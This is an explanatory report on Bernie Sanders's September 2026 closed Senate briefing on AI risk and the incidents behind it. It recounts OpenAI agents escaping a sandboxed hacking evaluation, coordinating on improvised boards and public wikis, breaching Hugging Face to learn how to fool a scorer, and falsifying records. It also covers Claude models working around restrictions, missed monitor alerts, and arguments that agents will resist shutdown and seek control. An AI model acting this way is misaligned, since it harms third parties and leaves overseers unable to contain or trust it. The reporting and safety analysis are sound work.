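# Bernie Sanders's Private Senate Briefing on AI Dangers, September 2026

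## What the briefing was and what is known about it

On 9 September 2026 Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, invited the other members of the US Senate, of both parties, to a private briefing on the dangers of artificial intelligence. The one-hour briefing was scheduled for the afternoon of Wednesday 16 September on Capitol Hill. The speakers were to be the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra.

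Two events had put the subject in front of Congress. In July, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the week of the invitation, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from OpenAI's rival Anthropic and said publicly that he feared the technology could escape human control. Lawmakers responded by calling for new rules, according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026). They already had many bills to choose from, but the United States still had no general AI law like the European Union's AI Act.

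### The letter and the guest list

Sanders sent the invitation as a "Dear Colleague" letter, the usual way for members of Congress to invite colleagues to events or ask for their support. The news site Axios saw the letter and broke the story. Curi (2026), in *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm*, quoted three passages from it. In the first, Sanders wrote that AI had been getting "enormous attention in recent weeks", for reasons he called obvious, and pointed his colleagues to Coxon's post about his resignation. In the second, he wrote that "Congress needs SERIOUS discussions about this issue" (the capitals are his). In the third, he announced a private briefing to discuss "this recent incident and the extraordinary dangers that AI poses for humanity". The briefing was scheduled for 4 to 5 p.m.

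The complaint about seriousness had already come up on 29 April 2026, when Sanders held a public, livestreamed panel with American and Chinese scientists, including Tegmark. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* records the complaint that the Senate had held "no serious discussion" of the threat. Unlike that panel, the September briefing was for senators only.

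Hinton, the best known of the three speakers, is a professor emeritus at the University of Toronto who won a Nobel Prize in 2024. He left Google in 2023 to talk more freely about the risks of AI. Tegmark works at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and co-founded the Future of Life Institute. In 2023, the institute published an open letter that asked for a six-month halt to training the most powerful AI systems and drew more than 30,000 signatures, according to Common Dreams's report on the invitation. Cotra was one of the independent researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in.

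No AI company had a speaker on the list. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* contrasted the absence of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta with the Senate's 2023 AI forums, where technology executives had seats. The same article described the three speakers as people with no direct stake in how Congress writes the rules. That is fair if a stake means a job at one of the companies, but Tegmark co-founded an organisation that has campaigned for a pause, so he has a side in the argument. The companies also had other ways to reach senators. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, noted that OpenAI was contacting congressional offices to urge them to pass AI safety legislation on the day the news of the briefing broke.

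The Next Web reported that, according to Axios, a pause on AI development would be among the topics. This went slightly further than the Axios story, in which Curi wrote that Sanders was the lawmaker behind legislation to pause AI development and was "bringing that debate directly to senators". Someone probably did raise a pause, given who was speaking and who had invited them, but the passages Axios quoted from the letter don't mention one and contain no agenda beyond the incident and the dangers.

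### A briefing, not a hearing

Common Dreams, working from the Axios story, reported that Sanders would hold a "hearing", then called it a "briefing" a paragraph later. LaCasse, writing for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, accurately called it a "closed-door session". Unlike a hearing, a closed briefing usually leaves no public record.

A hearing is a formal committee session. The chair, who belongs to the majority party, calls it, and the committee normally announces it in advance. Witnesses submit written statements, summarise them aloud and answer questions, usually in public. Any senator can hold a private briefing by finding a room, inviting experts and writing to colleagues. The experts do not testify under oath, nobody publishes a transcript, and senators do not vote. Sanders sits with the Democrats, who were in the minority in September 2026, so he could organise a briefing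 but could not have called a committee hearing on his own authority.

Nobody outside the room can check what Hinton, Tegmark or Cotra told senators on 16 September. By contrast, a Senate hearing two weeks later left a public record. On 30 September Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now runs a small research group called the AI Futures Project, testified to a subcommittee chaired by the Republican Josh Hawley. A recording and his full written testimony are online, and *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026) also reproduces his five-minute opening talk. Anyone can therefore hold him to the estimate he gave the subcommittee, which was about a 50% chance of AI companies automating their whole research process by the end of 2028.

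The Next Web suggested that a closed room removes some of the pressure to perform for cameras. A senator may well find it easier to ask a basic question or admit to being alarmed without a recording. But because the briefing was private, no outside specialist could correct an expert if they overstated something.

### The terms in the debate

The argument around the briefing relies on a handful of terms that politicians and reporters often use loosely.

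An **AI agent** is an AI model that carries out tasks by taking actions, whereas a plain chatbot only answers questions. A person sets a goal, and the model chooses a step towards it, such as running a piece of code or opening a website. Ordinary software carries out that step and returns the result to the model, which chooses the next one. Agents are useful because this cycle can repeat many times with little supervision, but that also makes their errors more serious than a chatbot's bad paragraph, since an agent that goes wrong may already have logged in to another organisation's computers. Agents can also work in large groups. According to Kokotajlo, the group that attacked Hugging Face had about a thousand.

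A **frontier model** is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. A model at the frontier one year may be unremarkable the next, so a law that defines the term by a fixed technical threshold goes out of date. Most proposed AI safety rules would apply to frontier models and the few companies able to build them, not to ordinary software. Developers and outside researchers run structured tests called **evaluations** to find out what these models can do and how they behave.

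**Superintelligence** means AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all tasks. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, since it can do nothing else. More specific definitions vary. Kokotajlo told the subcommittee that the companies were racing towards systems "better than the best humans at everything", and faster and cheaper too. At the April panel, Tegmark spoke of systems that would outperform humans at every job. Common Dreams described Sanders's bill as a ban on AI capable of surpassing human cognition. A system might reason better than any person and still be unable to do a plumber's job, so it could fit the last description but not the first two. A legal ban needs an exact definition, and each bill in Congress has its own.

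The fear behind most of the September warnings is **loss of control**, a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. A system is out of control if it pursues something its makers did not intend and they can't stop it, even if it isn't hostile.

*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from Senator Bernie Sanders's office dated 3 September, sets out a permanent ban on developing or deploying superintelligence and a temporary pause on advanced AI development until a federal regulator has established safety rules. The pause would cover a much wider range of work than the ban, which applies to one kind of future system. The pause proposed in the 2023 open letter would have expired after six months, but Sanders's version has no fixed length and could continue indefinitely if the regulator never acts. Coxon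 had written that a pause could be a solution.

### What happened on 16 September

The meeting took place. On 19 September, Fox Business ran an interview with Tegmark, *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon* (Cirrone, 2026), which presented his remarks as coming after "a bipartisan Senate briefing". On 22 September, HuffPost Greece reported in *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* ("Artificial Intelligence") (Fourlis, 2026) that Hinton had gone to a closed meeting at the Capitol on 16 September. The date, place and speaker match the invitation.

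Hinton is the only one of the three speakers whose attendance a later report confirms. The Fox Business interview makes it likely that Tegmark attended too. The only evidence that Cotra did is still the announcement.

Much less is known about which senators attended. No attendance list has surfaced, so it is unclear how many came or how many were Republicans. Axios called the briefing "bipartisan" a week beforehand, when the word could only describe the invitation, and Fox Business may simply have repeated the label. The public record is equally consistent with a room full of Democrats, an even mix, or a handful of senators with a crowd of aides.

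No detailed account of the discussion has appeared. The closest is a remark Hinton made as he left at five o'clock that afternoon. According to Fourlis, he warned that there was "one year maybe" left to set limits on AI. The remark is good evidence of what Hinton thought, and probably of what he had just told the senators, but not of how they responded. Tegmark's comments to Fox Business have the same limitation. He said he believed lawmakers were taking AI risks more seriously, and he argued for an "FDA for AI", an agency that would oversee AI somewhat as the Food and Drug Administration oversees medicines. As an invited speaker he was well placed to judge the mood, but he is also a campaigner with good reason to report progress. Cirrone's article linked his optimism to both the briefing and another event that week.

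A separate conference took place on Tuesday 15 September, the day before the briefing. CBS News' *In Washington, unlikely bedfellows like Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon talk* reported that Sanders and Bannon, an early adviser to President Trump, were both on the program to press for guardrails on AI. Both events crossed party lines, but Bannon's appearance at the conference is not evidence that Republican senators came to the briefing. Sanders also gave NPR an interview that Tuesday morning, reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders says Congress has gotten a 'wake-up call'* (Fadel, 2026). The interview took place more than a day before the experts spoke, so the "wake-up call" in the headline cannot be his verdict on the briefing.

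A third event that Tuesday has caused confusion. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked for unanimous consent to pass a "kill switch" bill, which would let the government shut down dangerous AI systems. Unanimous consent lets the Senate pass a bill at once unless a senator objects. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked the bill by objecting. Hinton commented on kill switches to CNN the same week. According to The News International's *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (2026), he thought one would not work in the long run.

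According to The News International, the bill was Kennedy's, Paul was answering Kennedy on the Senate floor, and Hinton was doubtful about kill switches. An automatically generated summary on HuffPost Greece's page, which carries a notice that it may contain errors, merges these events. It presents Hinton as proposing shutdown mechanisms and Paul as the senator who opposed him, which could give the unsupported impression that the two argued in person on 16 September. Whether Paul attended the briefing is unknown.

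The rest remains private, including what senators asked, whether the three experts recommended the same thing, and whether Sanders used the hour to seek support for his own bill.

### Which incident Sanders meant

In the letter, Sanders said he wanted the experts to discuss "this recent incident", a phrase that has been read in two ways. The passages Axios quoted do not name the incident. The Next Web took this to mean the Hugging Face break-in, which it said it had been following since July.

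The wording that Axios published suggests instead that "this" meant Coxon's post, which Sanders had just mentioned in Curi's account. The Next Web's paraphrase replaced "this" with "the recent incident", which removed the link to Coxon. The timing also favours Coxon. He had resigned that same week, whereas the break-in was about two months old, though new findings about the agents were still coming out.

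The Next Web's reading has some support. "Incident" describes a hack more naturally than a resignation. Curi also named "rogue AI incidents", along with warnings from people inside the companies, as a cause of the alarm in Washington. Axios quoted only excerpts from the letter, so a sentence about Hugging Face could have come between them.

Coxon's resignation and the warning that came with it fit the published wording better, though. The Hugging Face version is an interpretation that no quoted line of the letter supports. Which one is right matters less for understanding the briefing than for understanding the letter, because Sanders had also invited Cotra, whose most recent work was the investigation of the break-in.

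## The escaped AI agents and staff warnings behind the invitation

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident on 21 July 2026. A week later, *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence's top Democrat* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Senator Mark Warner would soon meet the heads of OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia in his office. Congress then left for its summer recess. In the first ten days of September, several more disclosures and Coxon's resignation renewed attention to the subject.

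### How the break-in happened

The agents were taking ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures how well a model can find and use security flaws in software. OpenAI switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability and relied on a closed test environment to contain them. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents escaped this environment and reached the public internet from 8 July, and between 11 and 13 July they took over parts of the systems that run Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) noted that agents also gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's own cloud infrastructure.

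OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. Hugging Face had already disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

OpenAI had earlier chances to catch the agents. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents in an ExploitGym run. The staff on call traced the activity and advised that the run could continue. In early July responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service, so they shut it down and made repairs. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, a day before the escape. It conceded that some "early signals" could have led to a faster response. This is probably the most damaging part of its account, because the monitoring tool worked and staff misjudged what the alert meant.

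### What METR's investigators found

METR, a research organisation that assesses the dangers of frontier models, published its findings on 26 August. It had earlier run a pilot assessment of the risk from agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an investigation by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The three spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the data.

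OpenAI gave the investigators more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had posted on an improvised message board, along with about 1,300 transcripts. Each transcript records one agent's actions and its "chain of thought", the notes a model writes for itself as it works. The investigators also questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. Roughly 1,200 found and used the message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face. (Kokotajlo's figure of about a thousand falls between the two.) Around 95% ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

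The trouble started with a badly made test, ExploitGym, whose developers estimate that some 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken into in the way the instructions require. Agents stuck on impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and shared what they found. In a shorter post under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) wrote that the agents had a cheat for the whole evaluation within four hours. But the agents expected the automatic scorer to check how they had got their answers and fail them for cheating, so large teams of them tried to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of that effort. METR inferred that the agents' main aim was to get information about the scorer, and that stealing answers was less important.

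OpenAI had never switched on the check the agents were trying to evade, so an agent that simply handed in the cheat would have passed.

Some of the behaviour METR saw is harder to blame on a bad test. The agents' notes show that they recognised the attack as outside their task but joined it anyway. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board before the attack joined quickly. Some, pressured by agents that had recruited them, gave up their own chance of passing so they could gather information for the group. About 7% of the transcripts contain falsified records of what an agent had done. The falsifications METR found were small trials meant for the scorer, and Greenblatt wrote that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. One researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained agents to work together in certain cases, which might explain part of the cooperation.

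METR could not follow that up, because OpenAI had set the limits of the inquiry. It covered 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from the last week. Similar message boards had been appearing since May, and agents went on breaking into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, but the inquiry excluded both. It also excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Fortune (2026) also noted the narrow dates.

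OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the text. METR stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR also admitted that, while drafting, it was conscious of not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators in. The investigators could not run the main research model themselves. There were too many long transcripts for people to read in six days, so the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the attack, to read most of them. METR wrote that it could not rule out that Sol had misled it.

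The evidence for the numbers is stronger than the evidence for the motive. The investigators could count messages and trace a sample of them back to the agents that wrote them. The evidence for the motive comes from the agents' own notes, often as summarised by another AI. Fortune (2026) pointed to research, some of it by Anthropic, showing that a model's chain of thought does not always reflect its actual aims.

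### The German wiki and the sites found after it

In a second case, Seetharaman and Satter reported in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Reuters, 4 September) that OpenAI's agents had turned DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers that anyone could edit, into another message board. Starting in May, the agents made more than 15,000 edits, in which they swapped tips on cheating at tasks, getting around OpenAI's restrictions and hiding what they were doing. When the site's moderator started deleting their pages in June, the agents made backups.

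Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd found the edits in late August while searching the internet for traces of unauthorised agents. According to two people familiar with the matter, OpenAI officials had known for weeks and had kept quiet while they dealt with the aftermath of the Hugging Face incident. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company confirmed the incident only after the Reuters story. OpenAI then called it a misalignment incident, meaning that the agents had departed from what people wanted of them, according to *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website* (SecurityWeek, 2026).

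Accounts differ on how long the activity lasted. SecurityWeek gave three months and The Next Web two, while Reuters gave only the starting month. The Next Web also wrote that no monitoring system had caught the activity and that outside researchers discovered it first. The Reuters timeline makes the second claim doubtful, because if OpenAI had known for weeks by 4 September, it may well have known before Von Arx and Byrd did. Von Arx and Byrd also noticed that OpenAI employees had repeatedly visited the site after the episode. If OpenAI did know first, failing to disclose the activity was as much a problem as failing to detect it. How OpenAI found out is not public.

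Four people told Reuters that some of OpenAI's investigators had wanted to look into such activity more widely but met resistance, including from legal advisers. OpenAI called the claim about its lawyers false. It also said the German activity was unrelated to the Hugging Face incident and did not belong in a report on it.

More sites turned up within days. On 9 September, the date of Sanders's letter, Satter and Seetharaman published *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, which drew on six sets of investigators who had been looking for similar messages on other sites. One researcher counted 18 new sites and Von Arx's group counted 23. Reuters could not check every claim, but everyone it spoke to agreed that there were more than ten. Most were obscure, such as a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts teacher had set up for a class in 2008. Fortune (2026)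 also reported new sites where agents had posted messages and shared data without permission.

Reuters reported that the behaviour on the newly found sites fell short of hacking and was in some ways closer to spam. OpenAI said it was carrying out a wider review and had found nothing else matching the "severity or scale" of the Hugging Face incident.

The agents on the wiki seem to have been answering research questions. Their behaviour is therefore harder to dismiss as hacking taken too far than that of the agents in the larger Hugging Face incident, which were taking a hacking test with safeguards off. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, told Reuters that rogue behaviour might not be confined to cybersecurity tests. He also considered the agents' tampering with the wiki a hacking attempt, which OpenAI disputed.

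Congress had not acted on any of this by the first week of September. Irwin (2026), in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, found that requests for hearings from Sanders and two House Democrats, and a letter signed by 20 representatives, had produced no results. No committee seemed to be preparing a hearing. The Senate was away until 14 September, so Sanders's briefing fell in its first week back.

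### Coxon's resignation and the insiders who backed him

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation on X on Tuesday 8 September. He had been a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, the last four months at Anthropic. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, Nolan (2026) quoted him accusing the companies of racing towards "self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI that could make itself more capable. He thought they cared more about beating each other and foreign competitors than about safety, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms 'gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that he also urged other staff to rethink their work.

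In his most quoted claim, he wrote that people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of ...", and that executives who choose sensible words for the press admit their fear in private. Two colleagues still at Anthropic confirmed this within hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads work on supervising AI systems, wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could come in the next few years, and that senior employees tended to be the most worried.

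Hubinger added that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was "not clearly on track to". The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* paraphrased him as saying the company was not on a path to finding a plan, which is a little stronger than what he wrote.

Coxon is a poor fit for the usual objection that AI companies exaggerate the danger to make their products look powerful or to attract rules that only the biggest firms can meet. He told Axios that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). He still owned shares in OpenAI, but accusing OpenAI of gambling with people's lives was unlikely to raise their price. The objection applies more to Hubinger and Marks, who are current employees.

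Coxon was warning about risks more than exposing hidden wrongdoing, although the headline used the word "whistleblower". He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he worried that a company under pressure to race would cut corners or skip steps in its oversight. He also said that models now detect when people are testing them, which makes good behaviour in an evaluation less reassuring. His account combined first-hand observations of colleagues and models with a prediction about the effects of competition.

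He was vaguer about the remedy. Forlini (2026) complained that he had not answered the most essential question, what anyone was supposed to do. The pause he had suggested was also in the bill Sanders had announced five days earlier, which may be part of why Sanders pointed his colleagues to the post.

The post had more than 150 million views by 10 September. That day Josh Hawley, who would chair the Senate hearing later that month, opened an investigation into OpenAI, and the Maryland Democrat Chris Van Hollen asked the company to let federal cybersecurity agencies assess its models. Both cited the Hugging Face incident. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) reported that OpenAI called the incident a warning about increasingly capable AI and pointed to its published investigation.

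In August, before Coxon left, Anthropic argued that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 1 September it disclosed that it too had paused some training and some cybersecurity evaluations after its Claude models took unauthorised actions. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that three incidents had prompted the change.

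### Whether the companies were losing control

In July, OpenAI failed to keep its agents inside their limits and didn't notice for days. It could still shut them down once it understood what was happening, and it later deactivated the research model. So "losing control" is a fair description of that month if it means failing to supervise the agents rather than being unable to stop them.

OpenAI made its first round of fixes in August. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company paused two weeks of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for succeeding, and kept its largest planned run on hold. Fortune reported that under the new rules, automated monitors should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. Staff then had to stop the run unless they could show within another 30 minutes that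 the alarm was false. On paper, these rules would have halted the June activity that the on-call staff let continue.

The repairs did not fully work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes another pause, from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. That pause began four days after the Senate briefing and covered training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models, so the company was at least willing to stop its most valuable work.

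OpenAI now trains its frontier models with no live internet connection and has its strongest models continually test the containment. Monitoring automatically stops a job if a model reaches the internet, and staff can cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Training offline is probably the most useful change, since it does not depend on anyone interpreting an alert correctly. The 35 seconds start only when somebody gives the order, and in June and July the delay came before that point.

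These are also the company's own descriptions of its safeguards. OpenAI says it wants to write "safety cases", structured arguments backed by evidence like those used in aviation, before continuing any major reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, calls them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aircraft.

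Anthropic's record since the summer is mixed as well. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a system that detects a model trying to escape a test, blocks the action and alerts a person. Anthropic also searched its recent internal evaluations and found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox, the closed environment for tests, to reach outside systems. But SecurityWeek reported a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026, that Anthropic's first review had missed. That review covered about 141,000 transcripts but overlooked the batch containing the break-in. The company found that batch in August while gathering material for METR.

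In October Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which described unintended actions Claude had taken on real websites, some of them belonging to US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. In one case a small Claude model sent a false tip about unsolved murders to the Philadelphia police, who treated it as spam and later complained that Anthropic had taken two months to detect and report it. Anthropic judged the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which suggests that it did not think the guardrails it had defended in August were enough on their own.

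### What the incidents mean for the extinction warnings

In September, Cotra wrote that the Hugging Face incident felt more than halfway to an AI takeover, while the investor Chamath Palihapitiya dismissed the alarm as "another Covid hoax". Palihapitiya's claim is easier to reject than Cotra's, because OpenAI, Hugging Face and METR all confirmed the break-in, and strangers found the wiki messages on the open internet.

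Several hundred agents attacked Hugging Face to get a passing score on an exam. An expert interviewed by Scientific American said the model "wasn't malicious" and was doing what its training had optimised it to do. OpenAI's October policy paper, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, pointed out that nobody had instructed the agents to target Hugging Face. Neither remark is as comforting as it sounds, because Hubinger and Marks did not claim that AI would hate people. They fear that very capable systems will pursue the wrong thing, and the attack is a small, real example of a system doing that.

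The harm was still nowhere near extinction. Agents copied private code and credentials, and a wiki operator spent hours cleaning up. For an AI system to kill everyone, it would need much greater abilities and some reason to use them that way, and people would have to fail to stop it. The incidents provide evidence about the last condition, because OpenAI's staff were slow to understand what its agents were doing. They provide little evidence about the other two, and METR's agreement with OpenAI ruled out asking whether the agents would have gone further. Hubinger's 10% is an informed person's judgement and can't be calculated from the number of break-ins. Axios, which took the insiders seriously, called their warnings "impossible to validate or appraise" and noted that nobody was describing an imminent threat.

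The best outside assessment since then is METR's October review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training, and it called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. The review covered only Anthropic's models as of July, and the company is working to make its models more capable, which would remove the main reason METR had for thinking the risk was low.

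## What Hinton, Tegmark and Cotra argue

Long before 16 September, all three speakers had argued their case in papers, talks and interviews. They probably made similar arguments to senators, though nobody has confirmed that they repeated any of them. They agree that AI companies are trying to build systems that nobody knows how to control, but they differ on how likely disaster is, how soon it could come and what Congress should do first.

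### Hinton's argument from digital minds

Hinton starts by arguing that AI models can share knowledge much faster than people can. A neural network, the kind of program behind today's AI models, stores what it has learned as a very large set of numbers called weights. Engineers can run identical copies on thousands of machines, let each learn from different data, and then average the changes to the weights so that every copy has what any one of them learned. People have to put their knowledge into sentences. In a June 2025 interview on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO*, transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), Hinton estimated that two people exchange perhaps ten bits of information a second, while copies of a model exchange trillions.

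Hinton disagrees with critics who say that language models only predict the next word and understand nothing. In One Decision's *The AI threat no one knows how to stop*, he explained that a model links each word to a long list of features, and that understanding a sentence means working out how the features of its words fit together. He thinks people understand sentences the same way.

An agent will do better at almost any task if it keeps running and has more resources. Hinton therefore expects capable agents to adopt the subgoals of staying in operation and gaining more control, even though nobody gave them those goals. Researchers call this tendency instrumental convergence. An agent might resist a shutdown simply because it can't finish its task once it is off.

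The last step is takeover. Hinton thinks a system far more intelligent than people could get its way by talking. Fortune (2024) quoted his prediction that AI systems would be "very good at convincing people", having learned from every novel ever written and from Machiavelli. In Fortune (2023), he argued that cutting such a system off from the internet would not be enough if it could still talk to somebody, and said he knew of no case in which less intelligent things controlled more intelligent ones.

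The weakest step in the argument is probably the claim that intelligent systems will seek control. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton, argues that the urge to dominate comes from evolution and has no necessary connection with intelligence. He thinks engineers can design systems that pursue only the objectives people set, within built-in guardrails. Hinton answers that control is useful for nearly any objective, including harmless ones.

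The Hugging Face incident partly supports Hinton. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*, recorded in September 2026, Cotra said the agents worked hard to get better internet access, often only because it might be useful to the group later. That looks like instrumental convergence. But she said they barely thought about humans, so the incident is much weaker evidence that agents will seek power over people. LeCun could also reply that nobody built these agents to his design.

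The incident fits Hinton's first step less well. The agents pooled their knowledge by leaving short messages as folder names on a shared server, which is closer to how people share knowledge than to averaging weights. Averaging weights is faster, but it happens within the developer's own training process, so the company still has a chance to intervene.

Hinton puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10% to 20%. He told *The Diary of a CEO* that this was a gut feeling. He thinks LeCun is too confident that people will stay in charge, and that those who consider extinction certain are also overconfident. His estimate is fairly low because people still build the systems and are resourceful.

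Hinton's most distinctive remedy is to give AI something like maternal instincts. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he pointed out that a baby can control its mother even though she is more intelligent. He hopes that developers can build systems that care about people like this, even after becoming more intelligent than them. He repeated the idea in TMTPost's *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*. Nobody knows how to do this, as Hinton admits, and a model trained to act caring might not actually care.

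Until someone works that out, he wants governments to act. He has said that the public must "put pressure on governments to do something serious about it" (Rogelberg, 2025). He told a 2026 conference in Geneva that AI needed strict regulation and that it was unclear whether people could coexist with superintelligence (Black Belt News Network, 2026). By October he was calling for an approval system like the Food and Drug Administration's, according to Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI* (2026).

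Hinton said in June 2025 that he did not expect AI development to slow down, because companies and countries were competing. Four months later he signed a petition against the "reckless development of superintelligence", Combs reports in *Bernie Sanders and 'godfather of AI' warn about unemployment*. The petition, which Tegmark's institute organised, asked for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely and the public supported it. These positions are compatible, since Hinton could support a prohibition without expecting one. In November 2025 he appeared with Sanders at Georgetown University and warned that people who lost their jobs to AI as smart as themselves would have no other jobs to go to.

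### Why Tegmark puts the risk higher

Tegmark put the argument simply when he told the April panel, "Just go down to the Washington Zoo and ask yourself who's in the cages," according to Broadband Breakfast. He has also tried to measure the problem in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, a 2025 paper written with Joshua Engels, David Baek and Subhash Kantamneni. The paper examines a plan in which people use AI models they trust to supervise stronger models, which then supervise still stronger ones. The plan matters because, as Cotra told 80,000 Hours in February 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all intend to rely more on AI for safety work as it improves.

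The researchers had language models play four games in which a weaker model tried to supervise or resist a stronger one. They rated the players with Elo scores, as in chess. If one player is rated *d* points above another, its expected score is 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), so a gap of 400 points gives about 91%. The researchers calculated that, with the best number of supervising layers, supervision across a 400-point gap would succeed about 52% of the time in a debating game and between 9% and 14% of the time in the other three, which involved social deception, hidden flaws in code and a war game. Success rates were lower for wider gaps.

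In May 2025 Tegmark put the chance that a race to build human-level AI would end in loss of control at more than 90%. He called this probability the "Compton constant", after the physicist Arthur Compton, who had estimated the odds that the first nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere. To get from the games to the 90% figure, a person also has to assume how large the gap in ability will become, and that a failure of supervision would lead to an irreversible loss of control.

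At the April panel Tegmark was less precise, saying that the risk was "likely to be a lot higher than 20%". His estimate assumes that AI development stays unregulated, and it covers the collapse of civilisation, a broader outcome than the human extinction that Hinton estimated. Their estimates would probably be closer if they answered the same question. The remaining difference seems to come from Hinton's hope that researchers will find a solution in time.

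Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object to the idea behind the zoo comparison. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that intelligence and power are different, and that an AI system's power depends largely on what people let it do. Engineers already have ways to limit systems they don't fully trust, such as restricted permissions, audits and automatic shutdowns, and none of these requires the engineer to be smarter than the system.

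Tegmark replies that the companies are heading in the opposite direction, since they openly want AI that can do every job and will have to give it the access those jobs require. The summer's events partly support both sides. OpenAI had restricted its agents' access, and the agents got around the restrictions. But the restrictions were poor, so their failure doesn't prove that stronger ones would fail too. A reader of Cotra's essay on the incident asked why OpenAI had not used a machine with no outside connections at all.

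### How an "FDA for AI" would work

Tegmark's main proposal puts the burden of proof on the developer. In the United States, a drug company needs the FDA's permission before it tests a new drug on people. It must then run trials and convince the agency's reviewers that the drug is safe and effective before selling it. Tegmark wants AI companies to make a similar case to independent experts at a government agency before they release a powerful system. At the April panel, he complained that AI was less regulated than sandwiches.

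Under this approach, a narrow tool that reads X-rays could pass with evidence about X-rays. A superintelligent system would need evidence that people could control it, which nobody can provide today. The approval rule would therefore in effect prohibit superintelligence until someone solved the control problem. This explains how Tegmark can campaign both for an ordinary-sounding regulator and against superintelligence.

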